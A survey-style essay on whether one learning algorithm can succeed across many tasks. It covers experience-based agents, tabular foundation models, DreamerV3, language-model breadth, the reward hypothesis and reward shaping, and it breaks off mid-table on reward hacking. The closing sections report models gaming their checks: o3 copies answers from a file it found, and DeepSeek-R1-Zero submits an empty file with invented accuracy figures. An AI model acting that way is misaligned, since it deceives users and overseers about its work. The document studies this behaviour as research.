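Language models fit the Bitter Lesson awkwardly because they use a general method and enormous computing power but get most of their knowledge from people's writing. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that this approach has produced very general systems, but predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from experience.

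Such an agent would use reinforcement learning and learn a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the consequences of its actions. It would keep adapting for months or years instead of training once. The main argument for this approach is that an agent can't learn directly from people's writing what nobody has yet discovered. An agent that learns from experience generates new data whenever it acts, and the data can become more informative as the agent improves. AlphaZero, which David Silver helped create at Google DeepMind, learned chess and Go without studying human games.

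Silver has since left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that the company aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Silver calls the planned system a superlearner. According to *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker*, a Dutch news report from Welingelichte Kringen, the company raised $1.1 billion, and Silver compared its goal of finding a single law that would explain all intelligence to Darwin's discovery of one that explained all life. Kahn (2026) reported in September, in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, that the company planned to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems.

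Games suit those methods unusually well because their rules provide a perfect, very fast simulator and a clear winner. An agent that needs a million attempts to learn a task can make them in 12 days at one per second, but would need more than 2,700 years at one per day. Experiments in biology or changes to a business often take longer than a day. A good world model would let the agent practise faster, but the agent would first have to learn that model from the slow real world, and practising in an inaccurate simulation can teach it the wrong policy. Some real-world mistakes are also irreversible, like the traps that Leike and Hutter describe.

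In July 2026 Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, also launched a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. The name matches Sutton's OaK architecture, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a policy together with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk towards the door until you reach it". The knowledge consists of predictions, consistent with Sutton's lecture slides, which define knowing something as predicting experience.

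An OaK agent is supposed to develop its own concepts by repeating a cycle. Suppose a robot notices that whether a door is open affects how much reward it gets. It then:

1. forms a feature that records whether the door is open;
2. sets itself the subtask of getting the door open;
3. learns an option that does this;
4. learns to predict where the option will leave it and what reward it will get on the way;
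5. uses these predictions to plan.

The robot can then build further features from what it has learned, such as whether a whole route is clear. Designers do not have to tell it that doors matter, which fits Sutton's advice to build in methods of discovery rather than the discoveries themselves. But OaK is a design whose parts have to work together over a long time, and the cycle does not guarantee that the robot will choose useful features from the vast number it could form.

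In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed justify continual learning with their "big world hypothesis". They say the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent can only approximate it, and must keep updating the approximation. For example, a forecaster might have room to store just one number, in a town where every day is 0 degrees for half the year and 20 degrees for the other half. The best fixed forecast, 10 degrees, is wrong by 10 degrees every day. A forecaster that stores yesterday's temperature and predicts it again is wrong on only two days a year. Continual learning helps here even though the climate never changes, because the forecaster is too small to store the calendar.

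The hypothesis doesn't establish how much continual learning would help a system as large as a current language model, which can store a great many calendars and can also learn from its prompt. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data, including data from simulators, "a big mistake" because they think no simulator can match the world. But Cowsik and colleagues trained networks only on computer-generated programs, and the networks got better at predicting real text and images, so an incomplete simulation can evidently still be useful.

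Continual learning also has a technical problem called catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new tasks overwrites what a network learned from old ones. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that regularly resets a few of the network's least useful units so that it can keep learning new things. Keeping old skills is a different requirement, so Sutton's claim goes beyond what the algorithm was designed to do.

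### Pretraining followed by reinforcement learning

The main rival view is that a general recipe already exists. Developers first pretrain a model on huge amounts of human text and other data, then improve it with reinforcement learning. The Decoder's report on Silver's departure says that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, believe language models can achieve a great deal. Their approach also uses experience. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* notes that reinforcement learning was used to train both AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, and the newer "reasoning" language models.

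Pretraining has a large advantage when rewards are rare, because an agent has nothing to reinforce until it gets its first reward. If an agent that acts at random solves a certain programming problem once in a trillion attempts, and a pretrained model solves it once in a hundred, the pretrained model can start learning from reward far sooner. In this approach, human text supplies the inductive bias that makes learning from experience feasible.

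The same bias could hurt the model on problems that need an unfamiliar approach. If pretraining makes the right approach a thousand times less likely than it is for a random agent, the model will need a thousand times as many attempts to find it. This is the strongest argument for Silver's view that language models are fundamentally limited by their reliance on human knowledge. Nobody knows how often this happens outside games, and reinforcement learning can gradually move a model away from human habits.

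Another criticism is that training normally stops before people start using the model. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and later left to found Core Automation, thinks continual learning is one of the last missing pieces, because people have no separate mode for learning. But developers could add continual learning to a pretrained model, so answering this criticism doesn't require starting without human data. The case for Silver's approach would be much stronger if an agent never trained on human text outperformed pretrained models at something with no perfect simulator, such as laboratory science.

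## How well one algorithm does across many tasks

The dispute over how to build a general-purpose learner depends partly on how well a single algorithm can already do on different tasks. Researchers measure this by running the algorithm on a large collection of tasks without adjusting it for each one. A good result can come from a better algorithm, wider training data, or tasks so alike that success on one nearly guarantees success on the rest.

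If several algorithms learn from identical data, any difference in their results comes from the algorithms. If one algorithm learns from two different bodies of data, any difference comes from the data. Resemblance between tasks is harder to rule out, and it can make a long list of tasks much less informative than it looks. When the results on N tasks all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as informative as the average over

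N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

unrelated tasks. For 150 tasks and a correlation of 0.1, that is about nine.

### Classifiers trained from scratch

Such tests have been run longest on tables, in which each row is a case and each column a feature. In *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?*, Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014) compared 179 classifiers from 17 families on 121 datasets to find the one most likely to do best on any dataset. Random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data, came first. The best version reached, on average, 94.1 per cent of the highest accuracy that any classifier achieved on each dataset. A support vector machine came second with 92.3 per cent.

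So someone who always used random forests would have lost little accuracy, although this way of scoring can make a poor classifier look good. If 90 per cent of the cases in a dataset belong to one class and the best classifier is right 95 per cent of the time, always guessing the common class would reach 94.7 per cent of the best classifier's accuracy.

Michael Wainberg and two colleagues criticised the study in the 2016 paper *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?* The study had no separate test set, so some of the cases used to choose a classifier's settings were also used to score it. It also left out runs that ended in an error, which could favour a classifier that crashed on difficult datasets. By the study's own statistical tests, random forests were not significantly more accurate than support vector machines or neural networks.

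Every classifier learned from the same rows, so wider training data can't explain the results. The results suggest that several quite different algorithms perform about equally well across a wide range of tasks, at least on the small, tidy tables that made up most of the collection.

### A network trained on synthetic tables

For years the usual choice for tables was gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. TabPFN, now a product of the German company Prior Labs, works differently. It is a transformer that learns how to learn from tables before it sees a real one:

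1. A program picks a random rule for generating tables and produces a table with it.
2. The program hides the labels of some rows.
3. The network predicts the hidden labels from the other rows, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the logarithmic loss.

Once the network has trained on many millions of these tables, a user can give it a real table as a prompt, and it predicts the missing labels by in-context learning.

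The training has a known ideal result. If D is the set of labelled rows, x a new row and y its label, the loss is lowest on average when the network's prediction equals

p(y | x, D) = Σ_φ p(φ | D) p(y | x, φ),

where φ runs over the rules for generating tables. This is the same kind of mixture as Solomonoff's, but over table-generating rules instead of programs. The researchers' choice of rules therefore supplies much of the inductive bias.

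Mindful Modeler's *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* describes the first version of TabPFN, from 2022, as a clunky proof of concept and the second as a serious contender. Noah Hollmann and colleagues' 2025 *Nature* paper on the second version covered tables of up to 10,000 rows. On classification, the second version took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours.

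Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a continuing public contest to compare such methods. They chose 51 real tables out of 1,053 and began with 16 models. The contest uses Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn wins and losses into a score. A method whose rating is d points higher should win a share of comparisons equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

*TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports the standings as of September 2026. TabFM+ is based on a pretrained model from Google. AutoGluon automatically trains and combines many models. RealMLP is a neural network trained from scratch on each table, and LightGBM is a version of gradient-boosted trees.

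| Method | All 51 tables | 36 tables with up to 10,000 training rows | 15 tables with 10,000 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | 1910 | 1824 | 2494 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1796 | 2293 |
| TabFM+ | 1823 | 1806 | 2003 |
| AutoGluon 1.6 (non-commercial) | 1786 | 1734 | 2097 |
| RealMLP, tuned and combined | 1474 | 1455 | 1608 |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | 1404 | 1372 | 1572 |
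| RealMLP, default settings | 1217 | 1212 | 1264 |

The "Thinking" version of TabPFN-3.5, which spends extra computing on each table, ranks first. Its overall rating is 436 points above that of the tuned RealMLP, which implies that it should win about 92 per cent of their comparisons, and it won 96 per cent. It beat TabFM+ only 57 per cent of the time, and the margins of error for their ratings overlap.

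The leader beats RealMLP more consistently on the larger tables than on the smaller ones, but by hardly any more. Its Elo lead grows from 369 points to 886, but Elo measures how consistently a method wins, not by how much. TabArena also estimates how far a method's error would fall if the user could switch to the best method for each table. For RealMLP this figure is 15.8 per cent on the smaller tables and 10.8 per cent on the larger ones, and for the leader it is 6.4 and 0.9 per cent. The gap between them is therefore 9.4 percentage points on the smaller tables and 9.9 on the larger ones.

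Switching to the best method for each table would have reduced the leading method's error by only 4.8 per cent over all 51 tables, even though the leading method was the best on only about 14 of them. So a single algorithm can come close to the best available result on most tables, even if some other method beats it on most of them.

The order at the top changes quickly. Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues reported in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that the previous Thinking version was more than 100 points ahead of AutoGluon in May 2026, but by September at least six methods had passed it. In a separate test on 19 datasets, the research firm AIMultiple ranked LimiX-2 first and TabPFN-3.5 third, with no significant gap among the top five. Gradient-boosted trees did badly in that test too.

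Whether TabPFN does well because of a better algorithm or wider data depends on what counts as the algorithm, as it does for any pretrained model. The trained network learned from the same rows as RealMLP, but the procedure that produced it also used millions of synthetic tables that RealMLP never saw. TabArena's results can't separate the two explanations because the benchmark doesn't include a model with RealMLP's design trained on those tables.

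### Tables on which the winner changes

TabArena tests each method on rows chosen at random from the same table as its training data. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) adds two harder kinds of test. In a temporal test, the new cases come from a later period. In a grouped test, they come from a source absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. The researchers kept 142 of the 1,128 datasets they examined and compared three untuned pretrained models with eight conventional methods, each tuned over up to 25 settings.

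The pretrained models were significantly better on half of the datasets, and at least one of them matched the best conventional method on another fifth. Conventional methods were clearly better on the remaining 42. Pretrained models seemed to do worse on datasets with temporal tests, but 57 per cent of those had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8 per cent of the others. When Purucker and colleagues analysed all the properties together, only having more than 100,000 rows and using a grouped test significantly predicted a worse rank for the best pretrained model.

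By September, TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall on the collection. Tuned neural networks still led on the grouped, temporal and large datasets, but TabPFN-3.5 matched the best rivals on grouped and temporal data when Jäger and colleagues left out tables with more than 100,000 rows. They had doubled the network's width, changed how it represents each cell, and added more synthetic tables with groups and with many columns. Since they made these changes together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

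They also made the changes in response to weaknesses that Purucker and colleagues had found. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but the collection is no longer an entirely unfamiliar test as a result. Forecasting provides better evidence of breadth. TabPFN-3.5, which had no special training on time series, beat an earlier version that Prior Labs had adapted for forecasting.

### One configuration for more than 150 control tasks

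Reinforcement learning algorithms have usually needed an expert to adjust them for each new kind of task. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tried to remove this step with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and practises inside it. They used one configuration for more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. DreamerV3 outperformed methods designed for particular groups of these tasks. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2025.

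Much of the work went into making different tasks look alike to the learner. For example, one game may give a reward of 1 for success and another a reward of 1,000, and a setting that suits one may ruin learning on the other. DreamerV3 compresses such numbers with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1),

which turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9. It also rescales the returns the agent expects, so that the same amount of random exploration suits tasks with frequent and with rare rewards.

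Each agent started from scratch and learned only from its own task, so pretraining can't explain the results. The results are good evidence that one learning algorithm can be broad in the practical sense, but they don't show that one trained system can be, because the experiments trained a separate agent for each task.

A more serious concern is that the tasks resemble each other. The 150 tasks come from eight groups, and the 57 Atari games, for instance, share a screen format and a joystick. All the tasks run on a fast simulator that gives a clear reward. The hardest task was finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which takes a long sequence of steps such as cutting wood, making tools and smelting iron. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to do it without human examples, although it received a small reward for each of twelve milestones.

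A successor, Dreamer 4, gets most of its knowledge from video that doesn't record the player's actions, and needs only a small amount of data with recorded actions. This makes it more like a language model, and its success no longer shows how much the algorithm contributes apart from the data.

### A learning rule found by machine

People designed the rule by which DreamerV3 learns. In *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched for a rule automatically. In their method, DiscoRL, a population of agents plays many games. A second network, the meta-network, takes in each agent's predictions, actions and rewards and outputs targets. The agent then adjusts its policy and predictions towards those targets. The search changes the meta-network so that agents trained with its targets earn more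 reward. Some of the predictions have no preset meaning, so the search can find uses for them that no designer thought of.

Oh and colleagues ran the search on the 57 Atari games. The resulting rule, Disco57, beat every existing rule on those games. To check whether it was merely tuned to Atari, they used the rule, unchanged, to train new agents on games that had not been part of the search. It outperformed leading hand-designed methods on ProcGen, a set of sixteen games whose levels keep changing.

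Two further comparisons used the same search method and changed only the games. The rule found using simple grid worlds did much worse than Disco57 on Atari. The rule found using 103 more varied environments did better than Disco57 on some unfamiliar games, including Crafter, a survival game. So how broadly a learning rule works can depend on the variety of data used to find it. This fits Sutton's advice to build in methods of discovery, but the inductive bias still comes from the choice of games.

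All the test environments were video games or puzzles, with a score and unlimited attempts. Success on ProcGen shows that an algorithm can work beyond Atari, but it may still work only on games.

### The breadth of language models

Language models are the broadest single systems so far. Developers train transformers in much the same way, with pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, for text, images, code and mathematics. The model handles a picture by dividing it into small patches and turning each patch into a list of numbers, as it does with fragments of text. TabPFN is also a transformer, but it can't write sentences because it has trained only on tables. Transformers can learn in all these areas, and a particular model's training data largely determine which ones it can handle.

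OpenAI's release of mathematical results on October 6, 2026 is unusually strong evidence of breadth within one subject. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, spanning number theory, topology, logic, theoretical computer science and statistical physics. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate computation, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

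Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the results came from one fixed procedure, with an average of about three hours of computing each. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), says that the model usually received a single prompt per problem. Exceptions included work on the Riemann zeta function. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. It also reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

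The fixed procedure makes it unlikely that experts adapted the method to each problem. Because the problems were open, the model couldn't have copied finished solutions from its training text. The release therefore meets the condition that a test of practical breadth should include tasks the designers didn't have answers to.

This result doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the data, since the model had presumably read a great deal of mathematics, and nobody has trained the same model without it. The problems may also resemble one another. Mathematicians treat topology and number theory as different subjects, but problems in both require a proof, and some methods of finding one may work in either. The unsolved problems are hard to interpret because some may be far harder than others.

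### Where language models are uneven

Results are less regular outside mathematics. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* (2026) summarises an annual survey of the field, whose figures come mostly from 2025 models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Best AI result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 93 | 81.2 |
| Reading clocks with hands (ClockBench) | 50.1 | 90.1 |
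| Questions about research papers (PaperArena) | 38.8 | 83.5 |

Newer models have probably improved on some of these scores. But the gaps were between abilities that models had at the same time, and people who can answer graduate-level science questions can nearly always read a clock.

An example from February 2026 suggests how such gaps arise. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. When the company Opper put the question once to each of 53 models, 42 recommended walking, which would leave the car behind. Yubo Li and colleagues later found that, in six open models, the short distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as strongly as the purpose of the trip. Walking is the right advice for most short trips, so a model could easily learn that shortcut from ordinary text. This looks like a problem with the training data, or with the rule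 the network learned from them, since a system that proves theorems can represent that a car wash needs a car.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, reports similar unevenness in the company's own research. Without help, its agents completed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent that involved launching them, and 25 per cent that involved writing code to run finished models for users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) gives rates for broader categories, from 69 per cent for communication to 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. The success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October.

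These were real assignments, so they are less likely than benchmark questions to resemble one another. But staff chose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from changes in those choices. If half the tasks were monitoring and half were code for running models, agents would succeed 52 per cent of the time at the rates above. If staff then made monitoring 80 per cent of the tasks, their success rate would rise to 68 per cent with no improvement in the agents.

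The differences between kinds of work are harder to explain this way. All the agents came from one company and were built with the same general recipe, so the recipe alone can't account for a gap between 79 and 25 per cent. The tasks may differ in how much relevant training data exists, how many steps they take, or how easily an agent can check its own work. OpenAI's figures don't separate these possible causes.

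Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that ease of checking also distorts benchmarks, because researchers prefer tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, and real work is often messier. If so, benchmarks on quite different subjects could all be easy to mark, and a model could do well on them without being equally good at work that is hard to mark. Mathematics fits this argument because a computer can check a proof. Naam goes further and concludes that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. But the rise from 23 to 46 per cent in seven months shows that performance on messy work is improving quickly too, even if selection accounts for some of the rise.

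Specialised models can still perform best in some fields. R&D World reports, citing the AI Index, that GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters, outperformed a model nearly 200 times larger. MSA Pairformer, a protein model about half the size of GPN-Star, beat the previous leading methods on a standard test. These results support Goldfeder and colleagues' view that a finished system benefits from concentrating on proteins. They are weaker evidence against a general learning algorithm, because both models are neural networks that learn from biological sequences, and their advantage may come as much from well-chosen data as from a special design.

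## Whether the objective fixes correct behaviour

A learner that does well on many tasks does well by some measure, and someone has to choose that measure. According to the specification claim, the objective and the limits on action mainly determine whether learned behaviour is correct. The argument for it has three premises:

- P1: The behaviour we want is the best possible by some objective, within some limits on action.
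- P2: The learner gets close to the best possible score on that objective.
- P3: Whatever scores close to the best in training also behaves correctly in use.

If all three are true, the learner will behave correctly, and its algorithm, data and inductive bias matter only because they help it reach a high score.

Correct behaviour can mean what the written specification favours or what the designer intended. For example, Sutton and Barto's robot earns a reward of 1 for each drink can it collects. If it learns to tip its bin over and collect the same cans again, its behaviour is correct by the specification, since nothing in the reward excludes it, but not by the designer's intention. P1 is true by definition under the first meaning, so it is only worth arguing about under the second. It then requires that some objective, perhaps with limits on action, captures the designer's intention. Without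 the limits on action, this requirement is close to a well-known conjecture about reward.

### The reward hypothesis

Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004: everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising expected total reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether this is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means.

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made a related proposal in "Reward is enough", that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward". The proposal concerns where abilities come from. An agent that had to earn reward in a complicated world might need to develop perception, memory and planning, whatever the reward was for. The proposal could therefore be true even if no reward captured what a particular designer wanted.

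Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that reward need not be a single number, and argued for agents that keep several rewards separate. Silver and colleagues had said that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and had treated methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases. For an autonomous taxi, the combination might add one point for each minute saved and subtract three for each unit of energy used. The question is whether people always trade off their goals at fixed rates like these.

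### Which goals a reward can express

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. A reward can express these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

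- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: anyone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in value, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
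- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that the first four axioms are enough to give every history a number, its utility, so that better lotteries have higher average utility. A designer could then set the reward for each step to the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But calculating that reward may require remembering everything that has happened. The fifth axiom guarantees a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action. The utility of a step t followed by a history h is then

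u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount that can vary from step to step.

Some reasonable-sounding goals violate these axioms. Suppose a taxi's reward is 0 for arriving on time, −1 for arriving ten minutes late and −10 million for a fatal crash. To avoid being late, it will take risks that add up to a one in ten million chance of a crash. A designer who thinks no saving of time can justify any risk of death violates continuity, and no finite penalty can represent that view. But every trip carries some risk of death, so this designer could never let the taxi drive, and the problem may lie more with the stated goal than with reward.

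Completeness is harder to defend. A person may have no view about how much justice to give up for more mercy, which is different from being indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that writing a goal as a reward function rules out incomparable and incommensurable values in advance.

Bowling and colleagues also show that a goal with a limit on an average can violate independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants to maximise profit while averaging no more than one complaint a day. Plan A earns 100 a day with one complaint, and plan B earns 150 with two, so the firm prefers A. If a coin toss decides each morning whether to follow the plan or leave the taxi in the garage, with no earnings or complaints, A earns 50 on average and B earns 75. B now averages only one complaint, so the firm prefers B. No single reward can produce this reversal, which is one reason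 to state some limits separately from the reward.

Goals that involve risk can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal chance and can then choose to receive another 0 or 1. The designer scores each policy by its average total minus four times the variance, which measures how much the total fluctuates. Always taking the 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.5. Taking the 1 only after a 0 always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1. If the agent's state doesn't record the first result, no Markov reward makes this policy better than all others. Adding that result to the state fixes this. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for when Markov rewards can express several classes of task, including risk-sensitive ones.

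### A task that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) starts from behaviour instead of preferences over histories. In its simplest definition, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if those policies all have the same expected return and every other policy has a lower one. The paper proves that some of these tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them.

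One of their examples has two states, with two actions in each. Suppose a robot alternates between a kitchen and a hall and can mop or vacuum in each. To try out both tools, the designer wants it to use a different one in each room, but doesn't care which is used where. Let the rewards be a for mopping the kitchen, b for vacuuming it, c for mopping the hall and d for vacuuming it.

| Kitchen | Hall | Acceptable? | Reward per round |
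|---|---|---|---|
| Mop | Vacuum | Yes | a + d |
| Vacuum | Mop | Yes | b + c |
| Mop | Mop | No | a + c |
| Vacuum | Vacuum | No | b + d |

The two acceptable policies earn a + b + c + d in total, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer chooses. Discounting doesn't change this, because it only shrinks c and d by the same factor.

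The robot's state lacks the information the task depends on. If the state also included the last tool used, the designer could give a reward of 1 for each change of tool. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others later showed how to repair such examples this way. The failure therefore comes more from combining Markov rewards with a poor description of the state than from reward in general.

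Such failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew tasks at random in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting Markov rewards could express only some of the tasks. The share was lower when the acceptable policies differed more. An efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward or establish that none exists, but it needs a full description of the environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

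If the designer wants one particular policy, however, a reward is easy to define: 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. This makes P1 almost trivially true, but the reward only restates the policy, and a designer who could write that down would not need a learner. The practical difficulty is finding a reward that favours the right behaviour in situations where nobody has yet worked out what that is.

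### Changing the reward without changing the best policy

Abel and colleagues distinguish between using reward to define a task and using it to provide "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn the task. A robot that gets no reward until it reaches its charging dock may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress. This practice, called reward shaping, can change which policy is best.

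Suppose the robot is five steps from the dock and earns 10 for reaching it, which ends the task. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step towards the dock but forgets to penalise steps away. With a discount rate of 0.99, going straight to the dock is worth about 14.5, while stepping forwards and backwards forever is worth about 50, so the best policy never reaches the dock. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case in practice, in which a boat-racing program went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

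Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a safe form of bonus in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′. Over a long run, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting state's potential remains. (If the task can end, the final state must have a potential of zero.) The bonus therefore changes every policy's value by the same amount and does not change how the policies rank.

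For the robot, the potential could be minus the distance to the dock. A step from distance 5 to distance 4 then earns 1.04, and the step back loses 0.95. Repeating this loop forever earns 5 in discounted bonuses, the same as going straight to the dock, but the direct route also earns the reward for arriving, which brings its total to about 14.6. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus without this form leads to the wrong policy in some environment. A designer using a different kind of bonus must therefore know something about the environment.

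### When one reward can stand in for another

Shaping assumes that the designer has the right reward. In practice, designers usually have only a proxy, a reward that stands in for what they want. Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward.

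One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth less to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, a higher score never means less value to the owner, because it requires cleaning at least one more of those two rooms, and the most the owner can lose in exchange is the kitchen.

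Small errors in the rooms' relative values can also be harmless or harmful. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for cleaning each room is safe if the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy gives a higher reward for cleaning the other two rooms than for cleaning the kitchen alone, even though those two are worth only 2.5 together.

The safe cases disappear if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 on both the true reward and the proxy that ignores the kitchen. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 1 on the true reward and 0 on the proxy, so the proxy ranks the two policies the wrong way round. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or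 if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The same holds among policies that score close to the best on the proxy. For a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that meets neither condition.

This theorem counts a proxy as hackable if it ranks any pair of policies in the wrong order, even if no learner would move from one to the other or the true loss would be tiny. Skalse and colleagues say that this definition may be too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some ordinary policy, such as typical human driving, and optimisation counts as reward hacking only if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the ordinary one. By this standard, a self-driving car that optimises an imperfect proxy but still earns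 more true reward than typical drivers is not reward hacking.

The theorem undermines the hope that a roughly right reward is automatically good enough. Skalse and colleagues recommend training a policy on a learned reward in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before using it.

### Errors in the reward and the ability to exploit them

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), by Alexander Pan and colleagues, tested nine faulty proxy rewards across four environments, including a traffic simulation. The researchers trained agents on these proxies and measured the results by the true reward. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others covered too small an area, or measured a related quantity, such as average speed instead of journey time. Average speed can improve while journey time gets much worse. If nine cars drive at 100 kilometres an hour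 while a tenth waits forever to join the motorway, their average speed is 90, which is higher than if all ten drive at 80.

Skalse and colleagues report that optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of the nine cases. More capable agents often did better on the proxy and worse on the true reward. Sometimes the true reward collapsed once the agent's network reached a certain size. This threatens the specification claim because a learner that comes closer to satisfying P2 can behave less correctly if the objective is wrong.

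Recent evidence is mixed on whether capability makes reward hacking more common. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero's 2026 survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the software company Cursor found more hacking in more capable models, except among GPT models. The benchmark ImpossibleBench gave a similar result, but with Claude models as the exception, and another benchmark, SpecBench, gave the opposite result. Rogero finds clearer evidence that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways.

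A reward can favour behaviour nobody intended even when the model doesn't cheat. Rogero recounts that OpenAI trained a model with a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The model learned to mention them, OpenAI used some of its answers to train other models, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up with the same habit.

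### How often recent models hack their rewards

Many tests of reward hacking use programming or data tasks, where an automatic check stands in for the user's real aim. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on tasks that they could solve honestly or by taking a shortcut. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log for certain records, but it found a file that already contained the answers and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a predictor and report its accuracy. It found that the checker never opened the predictor, so it submitted an empty file and invented accuracy figures.

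Each task had a standard version and a harder version, which had more data or tighter limits but the same shortcuts. The table shows how often some of the models used a shortcut, as a percentage of their attempts.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
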